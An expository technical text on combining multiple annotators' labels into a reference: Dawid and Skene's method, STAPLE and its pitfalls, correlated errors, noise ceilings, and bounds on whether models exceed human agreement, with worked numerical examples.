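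Separate error rates help most when annotators make one kind of mistake more often than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of varying quality, with three labels per item. When they missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, majority voting scored 0.794 and Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.881. In another simulation, without that imbalance or any annotators who were usually wrong, the scores were closer, at 0.854 and 0.887. These conditions favor the method because the simulated annotators had fixed error rates, as the model assumes, and the items were evenly balanced between positive and negative, unlike the words in a text or the pixels in a scan.

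### STAPLE

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, applied the same idea to outlines in medical images. Each pixel is an item with two possible labels, inside or outside the true region. Each annotator has a sensitivity p, the probability of marking an inside pixel, and a specificity q, the probability of leaving an outside pixel unmarked. The prior π is the probability that a pixel is inside before looking at its votes. The original version fixes π at the average share of pixels that the annotators marked.

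The estimation step calculates W, the probability that a pixel is inside, from the current values of p and q. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of W / (1 − W), because each annotator then adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

log-odds = ln(π / (1 − π)) + the sum of the annotators' contributions

An annotator who marked the pixel contributes ln(p / (1 − q)), and one who did not contributes ln((1 − p) / q). Suppose three radiologists, Dana, Eli and Faye, have these error rates:

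| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Contribution if marked | Contribution if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.9 | 0.95 | +2.89 | −2.25 |
| Eli | 0.8 | 0.95 | +2.77 | −1.56 |
| Faye | 0.6 | 0.95 | +2.48 | −0.87 |

Faye's mark counts for almost as much as Dana's, because both rarely mark anything outside the region. But leaving a pixel unmarked counts for much less when Faye does it, because Faye misses four in ten of the pixels inside it.

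With a prior of 0.1, every pixel's log-odds start at ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. If Dana and Eli mark the pixel and Faye does not, the log-odds become −2.20 + 2.89 + 2.77 − 0.87, or about 2.6, so W is 0.93. If only Faye marks it, the log-odds are about −3.5 and W is 0.03.

The update step then re-estimates each annotator's error rates, using W in place of the unknown truth:

new sensitivity = (sum of W over the pixels the annotator marked) / (sum of W over all pixels)

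new specificity = (sum of 1 − W over the pixels the annotator left unmarked) / (sum of 1 − W over all pixels)

Suppose the image has 100 pixels:

| Marked by | Pixels | W |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Eli and Faye | 8 | 0.997 |
| Dana and Eli | 4 | 0.931 |
| Faye only | 2 | 0.029 |
| Nobody | 86 | 0.001 |

The values of W add up to 11.85 over the whole image and to 8.04 over the pixels Faye marked, so Faye's sensitivity rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Dana's and Eli's both rise to 0.99. After a few more rounds, W is almost 1 for the 12 pixels that Dana and Eli marked and almost 0 for all the others. Dana's and Eli's sensitivities are now 1, and Faye's is 8/12. The only evidence for Dana's and Eli's perfect scores is that they marked exactly the same pixels.

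Researchers turn W into an outline by choosing a cut-off, usually 0.5. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999. Repeated rounds push most values of W toward 0 or 1, so the choice often matters less than it seems to.

Warfield, Zou and Wells tested the method in an earlier conference paper, *Validation of Image Segmentation and Expert Quality with an Expectation-Maximization Algorithm*, on a square whose true position they knew. One simulated expert outlined the square exactly, another drew it ten pixels too far left, and a third drew it ten pixels too far right. The algorithm recovered the square and estimated a sensitivity of 1 for the accurate expert and 0.88 for each of the others. Majority voting would also have recovered the square,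 since each of its pixels lies inside at least two of the three outlines, but it would not have produced the sensitivities. Researchers can use such estimates to rate a program on the same scale as people. On one brain tumor, a program had a sensitivity of 0.91, and three experts had 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00.

### When STAPLE only counts marks

With the starting error rates for Dana, Eli and Faye, any two marks raise a pixel's probability above 0.5 and no single mark does. The estimation step therefore gives the same outline as majority voting, despite the annotators' different sensitivities. *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (Van Leemput and Sabuncu, 2014) showed that STAPLE often reduces to averaging the annotators' outlines and keeping the pixels that more than a certain number of them marked.

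With many annotators, individual differences average out, and the log-odds depend almost entirely on the fraction f who marked the pixel:

log-odds ≈ slope × f + offset

A pixel is inside if f is greater than −offset/slope. The slope and offset are the same across the image, so it no longer matters who marked the pixel. Large areas where everyone agrees have a similar effect even with few annotators, because thousands of easy pixels make everyone's error rates look alike.

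The cut-off can be far below one half. Suppose 15 annotators all have a sensitivity of 0.8, and the prior is 0.1. With a specificity of 0.95, six marks are enough to include a pixel. With a specificity of 0.999, four are enough, because a mark from someone who almost never marks the background is strong evidence. More empty background in an image raises every annotator's specificity. It also lowers the prior, but the prior enters the sum only once, while specificity affects every mark. With a specificity of 0.999, four marks are still enough even if the prior falls to 0.01. Leaving more empty space around an organ can therefore enlarge its estimated outline even when the annotators' marks stay the same.

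Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested this on brain scans with hand-drawn outlines of ten structures. For each of 20 scans, they warped the outlines from other people's scans to fit and used them in place of annotators' outlines. They then looked for the cut-off on the average map that best reproduced STAPLE's result.

| Outlines combined | Average cut-off | Dice between STAPLE and the cut-off map |
|---|---|---|
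| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 37 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

With 37 outlines, STAPLE included pixels that only about six of them covered. As the number of outlines grows, the result gets closer to their union, the area covered by at least one outline. Warped outlines have different errors from outlines drawn by people looking at the scan, so the exact cut-offs may not apply to human annotators, but the algebra applies to both.

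Leaving out the pixels on which all outlines agreed raised the average cut-off to between 0.41 and 0.46. With only five outlines, the result then differed more from a simple cut-off (Dice 0.89), so the individual error rates did affect it. In an example from Warfield and colleagues with five outlines of part of a prostate, STAPLE kept the pixels that at least three outlines covered, and also those that only two of the better ones covered. But error rates are hard to estimate from so few outlines. With five outlines and the agreed pixels left out, STAPLE failed to find its own best solution in 55 percent of Van Leemput and Sabuncu's cases.

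The same data could come from accurate annotators who mark an organ or from perverse ones who mark everything except the organ. When the prior is close to 0.5, little in the model separates these explanations. In more than a fifth of the cases with 15 or 37 outlines and no agreed pixels, the solution with the highest likelihood swapped the organ and the background. STAPLE returned sensible outlines in those cases only because it got stuck at a solution with lower likelihood. Building into the model the expectation that annotators do better than chance removed the problem.

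### Simulated images with a known truth

In *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, Renjie He (2026) compared STAPLE with majority voting on synthetic images of bright ellipses on a dark background. Five simulated annotators drew each ellipse slightly too large or too small, and then the program flipped individual pixels at random.

| Share of the image inside the ellipse | Dice, majority voting | Dice, STAPLE |
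|---|---|---|
| 29.1% | 0.932 | 0.911 |
| 9.3% | 0.885 | 0.431 |
| 4.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 |

Renjie He attributes the decline to a feedback loop. When the object is small, its few pixels give a poor estimate of sensitivity. A low estimate makes fewer pixels count as inside, which lowers the estimate further, and this repeats until the outline is empty.

But an empty outline would have a Dice of 0, not 0.28. In another experiment in the same paper, STAPLE kept pixels that only about a third of the annotators had marked, which suggests that the outlines were too large. A rough calculation supports this. If five annotators each mark a random 5 percent of the background, the chance that at least one of them marks any given background pixel is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. An outline containing the whole ellipse and 23 percent of the background would have a Dice of 0.31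 for the 4.9 percent ellipse and 0.04 for the 0.5 percent one, close to the reported scores.

If that explanation is right, the simulation exaggerates the danger for hand-drawn outlines. People rarely scatter single marks across an empty background, and their errors mostly lie near the border, so even the union of their outlines would be much closer to the truth. The results also come from one author and only from synthetic images. *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs* combined several neural networks' outlines of the large intestine, pancreas and uterus on real CT scans. STAPLE did not collapse there, but it did no better than simple averaging, which is a reason to prefer the simpler method.

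STAPLE also assumes that each annotator's error rates are constant across the image. Renjie He simulated six annotators, three reliable only on the left half of the image and three only on the right. Majority voting had an average Dice score of 0.789, compared with 0.504 for STAPLE. A real annotator's reliability could also vary within an image. For example, a radiologist might outline clear borders well but guess where two organs touch.

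In a further experiment, a neural network given both the image and the annotators' outlines reached a Dice score of 0.999, compared with 0.836 for majority voting and 0.817 for STAPLE. However, the ellipses had a brightness of 0.7 on a background near 0, with noise of only 0.08, so a simple brightness cut-off could have found them without any annotators. The network was also trained on the true outlines, which researchers don't have when they need to combine annotations.

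Schlesinger, Jug and colleagues (2017), in *Crowd Sourcing Image Segmentation with iaSTAPLE*, tested the use of image information more realistically. Their method combines STAPLE with a model of the brightness of cells and membranes and the labels that neighboring pixels tend to have. They applied it to 1,584 crowd-worker annotations of a fly wing with more than 5,000 cells. Measured against a careful manual outline, it was more accurate than STAPLE throughout, and with all the annotations it got about 99 percent of the cells right. It also ranked the 179 workers slightly better, with an average error of 8.6 places compared with 10.1 for STAPLE.

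Cell membranes are visible lines, so the image mostly shows where they are. But using the image to build the reference can be circular when the reference is supposed to show what people consider evidence. Lampert and colleagues warn that this happens if the tested algorithms use the same image features that shape the reference. For example, if software moved every outline to the nearest bright edge, a classifier that relied on bright edges would match the reference better, even if the annotators had been looking at something else.

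### More than one right answer

The assumption that there is one hidden truth is easier to defend for some annotations than for others. A biopsy either contains invasive cancer or it doesn't. But Anna and Ben could both be right about the evidence that a post was hateful, even though Anna chose only the insult *vermin* and Ben also chose the call to *drive them out*.

Suppose six of ten annotators mark only *vermin* and four mark only *drive them out*. Majority voting removes the call for expulsion. Dawid and Skene's method would probably remove it too, and would count the four annotators' choices as errors. If these four had the same preference in other posts, their estimated accuracy would fall and their marks would count for less throughout the dataset, including in posts where they noticed something the others missed.

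*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to judgments of whether something was safe. The fitted model estimated that annotators recognized truly safe items only 50 to 61 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Some annotators may have been careless, but if they had different standards of safety, the model could represent that only as error. The paper stresses that the algorithm is working as intended, because its purpose is to recover one label. Researchers who want to preserve the spread of opinion need something else, such as a soft reference, which keeps the share of annotators who marked each word or pixel.

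### Errors that annotators share

The methods also assume that annotators err independently given the truth. If a word is truly relevant, Anna missing it must not make Ben more likely to miss it.

This assumption makes the calculation possible. For yes-or-no labels, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three annotators are enough if their errors are independent and their labels carry some information. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers because they must add up to 1. The model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the true share of positives. Two annotators would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

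Human annotators often break the assumption that their errors are independent. Radiologists who trained together may have learned the same habits, and a faint lesion is easy for everyone to miss.

If all the annotators make the same error, no calculation from their annotations alone can detect it. Suppose several dermatologists outline a melanoma along its pigmented border. The cancer might end there, or cancerous cells might extend two millimeters beyond it. The dermatologists would draw the same outlines either way, so any method that uses only the outlines must give the same answer in both cases. STAPLE would estimate the pigmented border, because the outlines vary slightly and independently around that line. It would also give the dermatologists high sensitivities, even if they had all missed part of the cancer.

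Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this. They write about language models as raters, but the proof applies equally to people. Let θ be the true share of positive items, and let f₁(r) and f₀(r) be how often the pattern of votes r occurs among positive and negative items. The frequency of r in the data is then:

(1 − θ) f₀(r) + θ f₁(r)

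If there is no restriction on how annotators' errors depend on each other, f₀ and f₁ can both equal the vote frequencies in the data. The formula then fits perfectly for any value of θ, so the votes contain no information about how common the true label is. Assuming that positive items receive at least as many yes votes as negative ones doesn't help, since equal numbers satisfy that condition.

Outside evidence can put bounds on the true share of relevant words. Suppose the majority marks 10 percent of all words (m), and a separate check against known answers shows that it marks at least 80 percent of relevant words (a) and leaves at least 95 percent of irrelevant ones unmarked (b). The true share of relevant words must then lie between (m + b − 1)/b and m/a, here between 5.3 and 12.5 percent. This range holds however strongly the annotators' errors depend on each other. But researchers rarely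 have known answers for rationales or region annotations.

When only some annotators share errors, checking how well the model fits may not reliably identify them. The evidence comes from medical research, which uses the same model to evaluate tests when none is perfect. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, of which tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients. They generated 504,000 datasets with different settings, fitted a model that assumed independence, and applied three common checks.

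| | Residual correlations | G² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found some lack of fit | 74.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Flagged tests 1 and 2, which shared errors | 12.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Flagged tests 3 and 4, which did not | 64.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

The checks flagged tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, about five times as often as tests 1 and 2, which did. This is probably because the model treats agreement between tests 1 and 2 as evidence of the truth. When tests 3 and 4 both detect a case that the others missed, the model treats both results as false positives, so tests 3 and 4 appear to share errors. Consistent with this, the model tended to underestimate the specificities of tests 3 and 4 and to overestimate the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2, by a median of 0.094. If two of four annotators had trained together and learned to make the same errors, the method could similarly build those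 errors into the reference and underrate the two annotators who avoided them.

Modeling the dependence between annotators does not fully solve the problem either. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different kinds of dependence fitted the same data equally well but gave different estimates of accuracy.

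Still, the practical alternative is often to rely on one annotator, which is usually worse. In another set of simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Combining phrases

Voting on each word separately can break up the phrases that annotators chose. Suppose Anna marked *those people are vermin*, Ben marked *vermin* and *drive them out*, and a third annotator, Cleo, marked *the town should drive them*. The words with at least two votes are *vermin*, *drive* and *them*. The reference therefore contains *drive them* without *out*, although only Cleo ended a phrase at *them*, and she also marked *the town should*.

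One remedy is to treat the truth as a chain, in which each word's relevance depends on the relevance of the word before it. Suppose a word has a 0.7 probability of being relevant if the previous word is relevant, and a 1/30 probability if it isn't. Then 10 percent of words are relevant overall, the same as the prior in the pixel example.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Faye annotate words with the same error rates as before, and only Faye marks a certain word. Judged on its own, the word has a probability of 0.03 of being relevant. But if the words on both sides are certainly relevant, the odds that it is relevant before anyone votes are (0.7 × 0.7) to (0.3 × 1/30), or 49 to 1, instead of 1 to 9. With the same three votes, the probability rises to 0.93. If nobody had marked the word, the probability would be 0.31, so the method does not automatically treat a word between two relevant words as relevant.

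In practice, the true labels of neighboring words are uncertain too, so a hidden Markov model, the standard model for such chains, passes probabilities along the text in both directions before it re-estimates the annotators' error rates. It can also distinguish the first word of a phrase from later ones, so that two adjacent phrases aren't merged. Schlesinger and colleagues' model treats neighboring pixels similarly in two dimensions.

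Annotators' errors also tend to occur together. Someone who misses a phrase misses all of its words at once, so a model that treats these as separate errors counts one oversight several times. A fuller model lets each annotator's decision depend on whether they marked the previous word, but it needs more data per annotator, which is a problem when crowd workers each highlight only a few short posts. Because this model links only nearby words, it can restore the missing *out* but can't show whether the insult or the call for expulsion is the better evidence.

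### How the reference changes the ranking of algorithms

Errors in a reference would matter less if they lowered every algorithm's score equally. Lampert and colleagues tested whether they do on four image tasks, with four algorithms for each. They scored the algorithms against individual annotators and against several combined references, including majority voting, STAPLE and a stricter vote requiring three-quarters of the annotators to agree.

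| Task | Annotators | Different rankings | Places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boundaries in photographs | 5 | 3 | second to fourth |
| Fissures in an aerial image | 13 | 3 | first to third |
| Landslides in a satellite image | 5 | 1 | none |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 2 | 3 | second to fourth |

Only two of the three rankings for photographs came from the choice of reference. The other came from the benchmark's own scoring rule, which tolerates small shifts in a boundary.

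On the fissures, all 13 annotators agreed on only 0.7 percent of the pixels that any of them had marked. Nine annotators' marks each produced the same ranking of the algorithms, as did majority voting. The other four annotators' marks each produced a second ranking, as did STAPLE. The three-quarters vote produced a third ranking, with a different winner, that matched no individual annotator's. Expertise did not explain the split between the nine and the four, since both groups included experts and people with no experience of fissures.

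Algorithms generally scored higher against the majority vote than against any single annotator, because the vote kept the most obvious features, which algorithms also find most easily. Some of their lowest scores came from a reference that included every pixel anyone had marked. Scores against STAPLE were usually close to the average of the scores against individual annotators, but less reliably when there were few annotators or they disagreed strongly.

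In three of the four tasks, the best algorithm stayed first under every reference. Lampert and colleagues attribute this partly to its large lead, and expect that algorithms with closer scores would have changed rank. The study also compared algorithms for finding features, not attention maps, and four tasks are too few to show how often rankings change.

Agreement between annotators did not guarantee a stable ranking. On the landslides, where the ranking did not change, the F1 between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The two people who marked blood vessels had an F1 of 0.74, within that range, but using one person's annotations instead of the other's moved a nearest-neighbor classifier from last place to second.

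## Does agreement between annotators cap a model's score?

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, as the attention map did with Anna and Ben in the invented post about "vermin". Many researchers nonetheless treat inter-annotator agreement as the highest score a model can reach. If two people who mark the same texts have an F1 of 0.64 with each other, these researchers would wrongly conclude that a model scoring 0.64 has no room to improve.

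Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators caps a model's score. They quote six papers that make the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none cites a source, and a professional literature search service found none either. Resnik and Lin are more careful than most, writing that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Errors in the reference labels limit what researchers can measure, because even a perfect model loses points for them. But when annotators err independently, that limit, called the noise ceiling, is higher than their agreement with each other.

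### A perfect model and imperfect annotators

Suppose 10 of the 100 words in a text are relevant. Each annotator independently marks each relevant word with probability 0.8 and each irrelevant word with probability 2/90. On average, an annotator marks 8 relevant words and 2 irrelevant ones.

Two annotators both mark a given relevant word with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they share 6.4 relevant words on average. They also share 90 × (2/90)² = 0.04 irrelevant ones:

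F1 between two annotators = 2 × 6.44 / (10 + 10) = 0.64

A perfect model marks exactly the 10 relevant words and shares 8 of them with each annotator:

F1 between the model and one annotator = 2 × 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.80

The model agrees with an annotator more often than a second annotator does, because the comparison with the model involves only one person's errors instead of two people's. Cohen's kappa is also higher for the model, at 0.78 compared with 0.60 between annotators.

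A majority vote of three annotators removes many of the errors. It includes each relevant word with probability 0.896 and each irrelevant word with probability about 0.0015. On average it contains 8.96 relevant words and 0.13 irrelevant ones, so the perfect model's F1 is 2 × 8.96 / (10 + 9.09), or 0.94.

| Reference | F1 of another annotator | F1 of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.64 | 0.80 |
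| Majority of three | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Majority of five | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Each of these figures is the expected number of shared words divided by the expected average size of the two sets. The average F1 over many texts would differ slightly, because the number of marked words varies from text to text.

The last column is the noise ceiling. It rises with the number of annotators used to build the reference, even though the individual annotators have not improved.

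### The ceiling for correlations

When people and models give each word or pixel a graded score, researchers usually compare the scores by correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman's attenuation formula describes how noise lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model's scores × reliability of the reference)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that is not noise. Suppose each annotator's score for a word is its true importance plus independent noise, and the true importance accounts for 60 percent of the variance. Two annotators' scores have only the true importance in common, so their correlation is 0.60, which is also the reliability of one annotator's scores. A perfect model's scores equal the true importance, so their correlation with one annotator's scores is the square root of that reliability, √0.60, or about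 0.77.

Averaging several annotators cancels out some of their noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k annotators whose correlation with each other is r:

reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three annotators and r = 0.60, the reliability is 1.8/2.2, or 0.82. The noise ceiling is its square root, 0.90.

The same formulas show how good a model must be to agree with one annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. A noise-free model whose correlation with the truth is ρ has a correlation of ρ√r with one annotator. This exceeds r, the correlation between annotators, whenever ρ is greater than √r, here 0.77. Since √r is also one annotator's correlation with the truth, the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other exactly when it is closer to the truth than a single annotator is. This conclusion does not follow if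 the errors are not independent or if there is no single truth.

### Leave-one-out ceilings

Researchers don't know the true scores, so they often estimate the ceiling by comparing each person with everyone else. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) did this in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, a study of human and machine vision. Thirty people identified objects shown for 40 milliseconds in different parts of a screen, and the researchers mapped where each person recognized objects best. They then correlated each person's map with those of the other 29, averaged the 30 results, and divided the correlations between models and people by that average.

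This estimate is called the lower bound of the noise ceiling. It is slightly too low because the average of the other people's scores still contains some noise. For an upper bound, researchers can include each person's own data in the average, which lets that person's noise match itself. If the correlation between two people is 0.60, the bounds are:

| Number of people | Lower bound | Upper bound |
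|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The true ceiling against one person is 0.77 in both rows, but with four people, a model that scores 0.72 could appear to be either above the ceiling or well below it.

Dividing a model's score by the ceiling is meant to correct for noise in the reference, but the ceiling must be calculated for that same reference. The bounds above apply to a model compared with one person at a time. A perfect model would have a correlation of 0.99 with the average of all 30 people, and a noise-free model with a true correlation of 0.80 would score 0.79. Dividing that 0.79 by the single-person ceiling of 0.77 would give 1.03, which is higher than a correlation can be.

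The same mistake is possible with F1. In the 100-word text, suppose a model finds 5 of the 10 relevant words and adds 5 irrelevant ones at random. Its F1 is 0.50 against the truth and 0.47 against the majority of three annotators. Dividing 0.47 by the perfect model's score of 0.94 recovers the 0.50, but dividing it by a fourth annotator's score of 0.75 gives 0.63. A fourth annotator's score is a reasonable human benchmark, but using it as the noise ceiling overstates the model's F1.

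When the ceiling is low, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the ratio of the model's score to the ceiling. If a model's correlation with human annotations is 0.10 and the estimated ceiling is 0.20, give or take 0.10, the model could have reached anywhere from a third of the ceiling to all of it. Researchers who compare attention maps with image regions should therefore report the raw score and the ceiling as well as the ratio. If several rationales are valid, even a precise ratio is hard to interpret, because the annotators' rationales are not all noisy versions of one true one.

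### Models that beat the agreement between annotators

Richie and colleagues tested the supposed limit with their two simulated annotators, who had identical standards but chose each label partly at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labeled by each annotator, and compared the model and both annotators on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 with the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators.

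A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other if it is more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators each independently have a 0.8 probability of labeling an item positive. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always chooses the more likely label agrees with each of them with probability 0.80.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their standards differed, whether the model chose labels partly at random, and how much weight the annotators gave to a variable hidden from the model. The model had a lower F1 than the annotators in only 8 of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators used the hidden variable, and in seven the model chose its labels partly at random. In the eighth, the model and the annotators were both consistent, and the annotators had identical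 standards and relied heavily on the hidden variable.

Differences between the annotators' standards increased the model's lead. When one annotator was strict and the other lenient, the model learned a threshold between the two, which brought it closer to each of them than they were to each other. But if the strict annotator was right, the model was less accurate than that annotator. A model can therefore exceed the agreement between annotators just by learning a compromise between their standards.

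These simulated tasks had only one or two variables, while real models have to learn far more complicated judgments from text or images. But Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in courtroom testimony. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute an upper limit, but these 20 don't show how often models exceed annotator agreement, because Boguslav and Cohen searched for such cases.

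Some of the 20 also had only low human agreement to beat. People judging the courtroom testimony did only slightly better than chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.20. In a competition on clinical notes, many systems beat the agreement between two annotators, but only a few beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled their differences. The second comparison is fairer because the adjudicator's version usually serves as the reference. Similarly, in the 100-word example, an annotator's F1 is 0.64 with another annotator but 0.75 with a majority of three.

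*Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (Foley, 2018) gives a reason to distrust scores above the human level. Foley used 343 web pages that several people had rated for controversy. He repeatedly simulated a model by using a randomly chosen person's rating of each page as the prediction and another random rating as the truth. The median score was 0.852, where 0.5 is chance, and 90 percent of the simulations scored between 0.818 and 0.884. The best published model had scored 0.856. Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted and that researchers should not believe higher scores without more annotations.

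Foley is right that 343 pages may be too few to tell good models apart. But the simulation replaces the model with a single inconsistent human, so it estimates human performance rather than the noise ceiling. A model that scored 0.90 might have learned the dataset's errors, or it might have been more consistent than one person. Testing it on new pages with new annotators would help distinguish between these explanations, provided the new annotators did not share the old ones' biases.

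### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can be used to set limits on accuracy even when nobody knows the correct labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on a model's, each of which depends on an assumption. If both assumptions hold and the model's lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

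The maximum for people assumes that one annotator is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Take two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂:

1. They agree whenever both are right, so they agree at least as often as both are right.
2. By the assumption, both are right with a probability of at least a₁ × a₂.
3. Their agreement is therefore at least a₁ × a₂.

Averaging over every possible pair, including each annotator paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. Taking the square root gives:

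average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement)

The minimum for a model compares its labels with a reference, such as the majority vote. Where the reference is right, the model matches it exactly when the model is right too. Where the reference is wrong, the model matches it only by making the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model is at least as likely to choose the right label as the reference's wrong one. Counting the model's right answers there instead of its matching mistakes therefore cannot lower the total:

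share of items on which the model matches the reference ≤ accuracy of the model

To test both assumptions, Xu and colleagues used a computer to generate images of 20 to 40 colored shapes, so that the right answers were known, and asked ten crowd workers to name the most common color or shape. On the color task, workers were right 83.6 percent of the time overall and 85.0 percent of the time when another worker was right. On the shape task, the figures were 54.2 and 58.6 percent. The first assumption held narrowly in both tasks.

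The second assumption held too. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, a weak model was right 57.9 percent of the time and a stronger one 89.5 percent. On the color task, both models were always right in such cases. But each task had only 100 images, and the models had learned from generated images rather than the workers' answers, so they had no opportunity to pick up the workers' mistakes.

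Xu and colleagues then applied the limits to two well-known language datasets, one of film-review sentiment and one of natural language inference, and to several early language models:

| | Film reviews, two labels | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for people, proven | 0.960 | 0.904 |
| Maximum for people, approximate | 0.939 | 0.879 |
| Earlier model | 0.949 (BERT-large) | 0.899 (pretrained transformer) |
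| Later model | 0.971 (StructBERT) | 0.919 (SemBERT) |

The approximate maximum leaves out the pairs in which an annotator agrees with themselves, which makes it lower but no longer a guaranteed maximum. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree half the time. Their average accuracy is 0.75, which is higher than the approximate maximum of √0.5, or about 0.71.

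All four models exceed the approximate maximum, but only StructBERT and SemBERT exceed the proven one. Xu and colleagues used the approximate maximum to calculate a confidence of 0.9999 that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator. The same formula gives a confidence of only about 0.7 with the proven maximum.

The assumption about the model's errors is more doubtful. Unlike the models in the test with colored shapes, these four learned from labels that people had assigned. If the people who labeled the training data habitually made the same mistakes as those who labeled the test data, the models could have learned those mistakes and received credit for them.

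### Errors that all annotators share

Suppose every annotator of the 100-word text marks the same 8 relevant words and the same 2 irrelevant ones, so they agree perfectly. A model that marks exactly the 10 relevant words shares only 8 with the annotators and gets an F1 of 0.80, while a model that copies their marks, including the errors, gets an F1 of 1.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
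| F1 between annotators | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Perfect model against one annotator | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perfect model against a majority of three | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In both cases, each annotator marks 8 relevant words and 2 irrelevant ones, so agreement between annotators alone does not determine the perfect model's score.

Xu and colleagues' minimum can also be too high when a model shares the annotators' errors. The copying model matches the reference on all 100 words, so the minimum for its accuracy is 1, but its actual accuracy is 0.96 because it misses 2 relevant words and marks 2 irrelevant ones. The assumption fails because the model is never right where the annotators are wrong.

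Real datasets probably contain both kinds of error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) trained models to find objects in street scenes, using either the original annotations or a refined version that added missing objects. The models generally scored best when the training and test annotations came from the same version. One would expect this if models learn the patterns in their training annotations, including what those annotations leave out.

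The comparison alone cannot show which version is better. Some models trained on the refined version scored higher on both versions, and Grounding DINO, which was trained on neither, scored higher on the refined annotations of two datasets. Both results are evidence for the refined version. According to the paper, an independent test would need a third set of annotations or another task.

Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*, use the term "peak ground truth" for the similarity to a reference beyond which a model no longer improves at its real task and starts to fit errors in the annotations. In the 100-word text, that point is an F1 of 0.80 against one annotator. A model can score higher only by omitting relevant words that the annotator missed or adding irrelevant words that the annotator marked.

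Kofler and colleagues propose estimating the peak from agreement. They expect it to lie between the agreement of different annotators and the agreement of one annotator with their own earlier marks. This range can be too low, as the 100-word text shows. If all errors are momentary lapses, annotators who repeat the task make new, independent errors, so their F1 with their own earlier marks is 0.64, the same as with another annotator's. Both ends of the range are then 0.64, although a model's score could rise to 0.80.

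When annotators all make the same errors, the estimated range is too high. They agree perfectly with each other and with themselves, so the estimated peak is 1, while the real peak is still 0.80. Kofler and colleagues warn that systematic errors inflate both ends of their range. The estimate is therefore least reliable when annotators share a bias, which is when a developer most needs to know where to stop.

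### How many texts and annotators a comparison needs

Even if annotators share no bias, researchers comparing two models can pick the wrong one if the sample is too small. With a fixed budget, they must decide whether to pay for more texts or for more annotators per text.

Suppose they score both models against each annotator separately and average the difference in F1. With N texts, K annotators per text and different annotators for each text, the variance of that average is:

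V(texts)/N + V(annotators)/(NK)

V(texts) is how much the difference between the models varies from text to text, and V(annotators) is how much it varies between annotators of the same text. More texts reduce both terms, but more annotators per text reduce only the second. With 1,000 annotations, a standard deviation of 0.2 from each source and a true difference of 0.03, the options are:

| Annotators per text | Texts | Standard error | True difference in standard errors |
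|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.015 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.021 | 1.4 |

Researchers usually require a difference of about two standard errors. In this example, they would probably detect the better model with one annotator per text, but would often miss it with five or ten.

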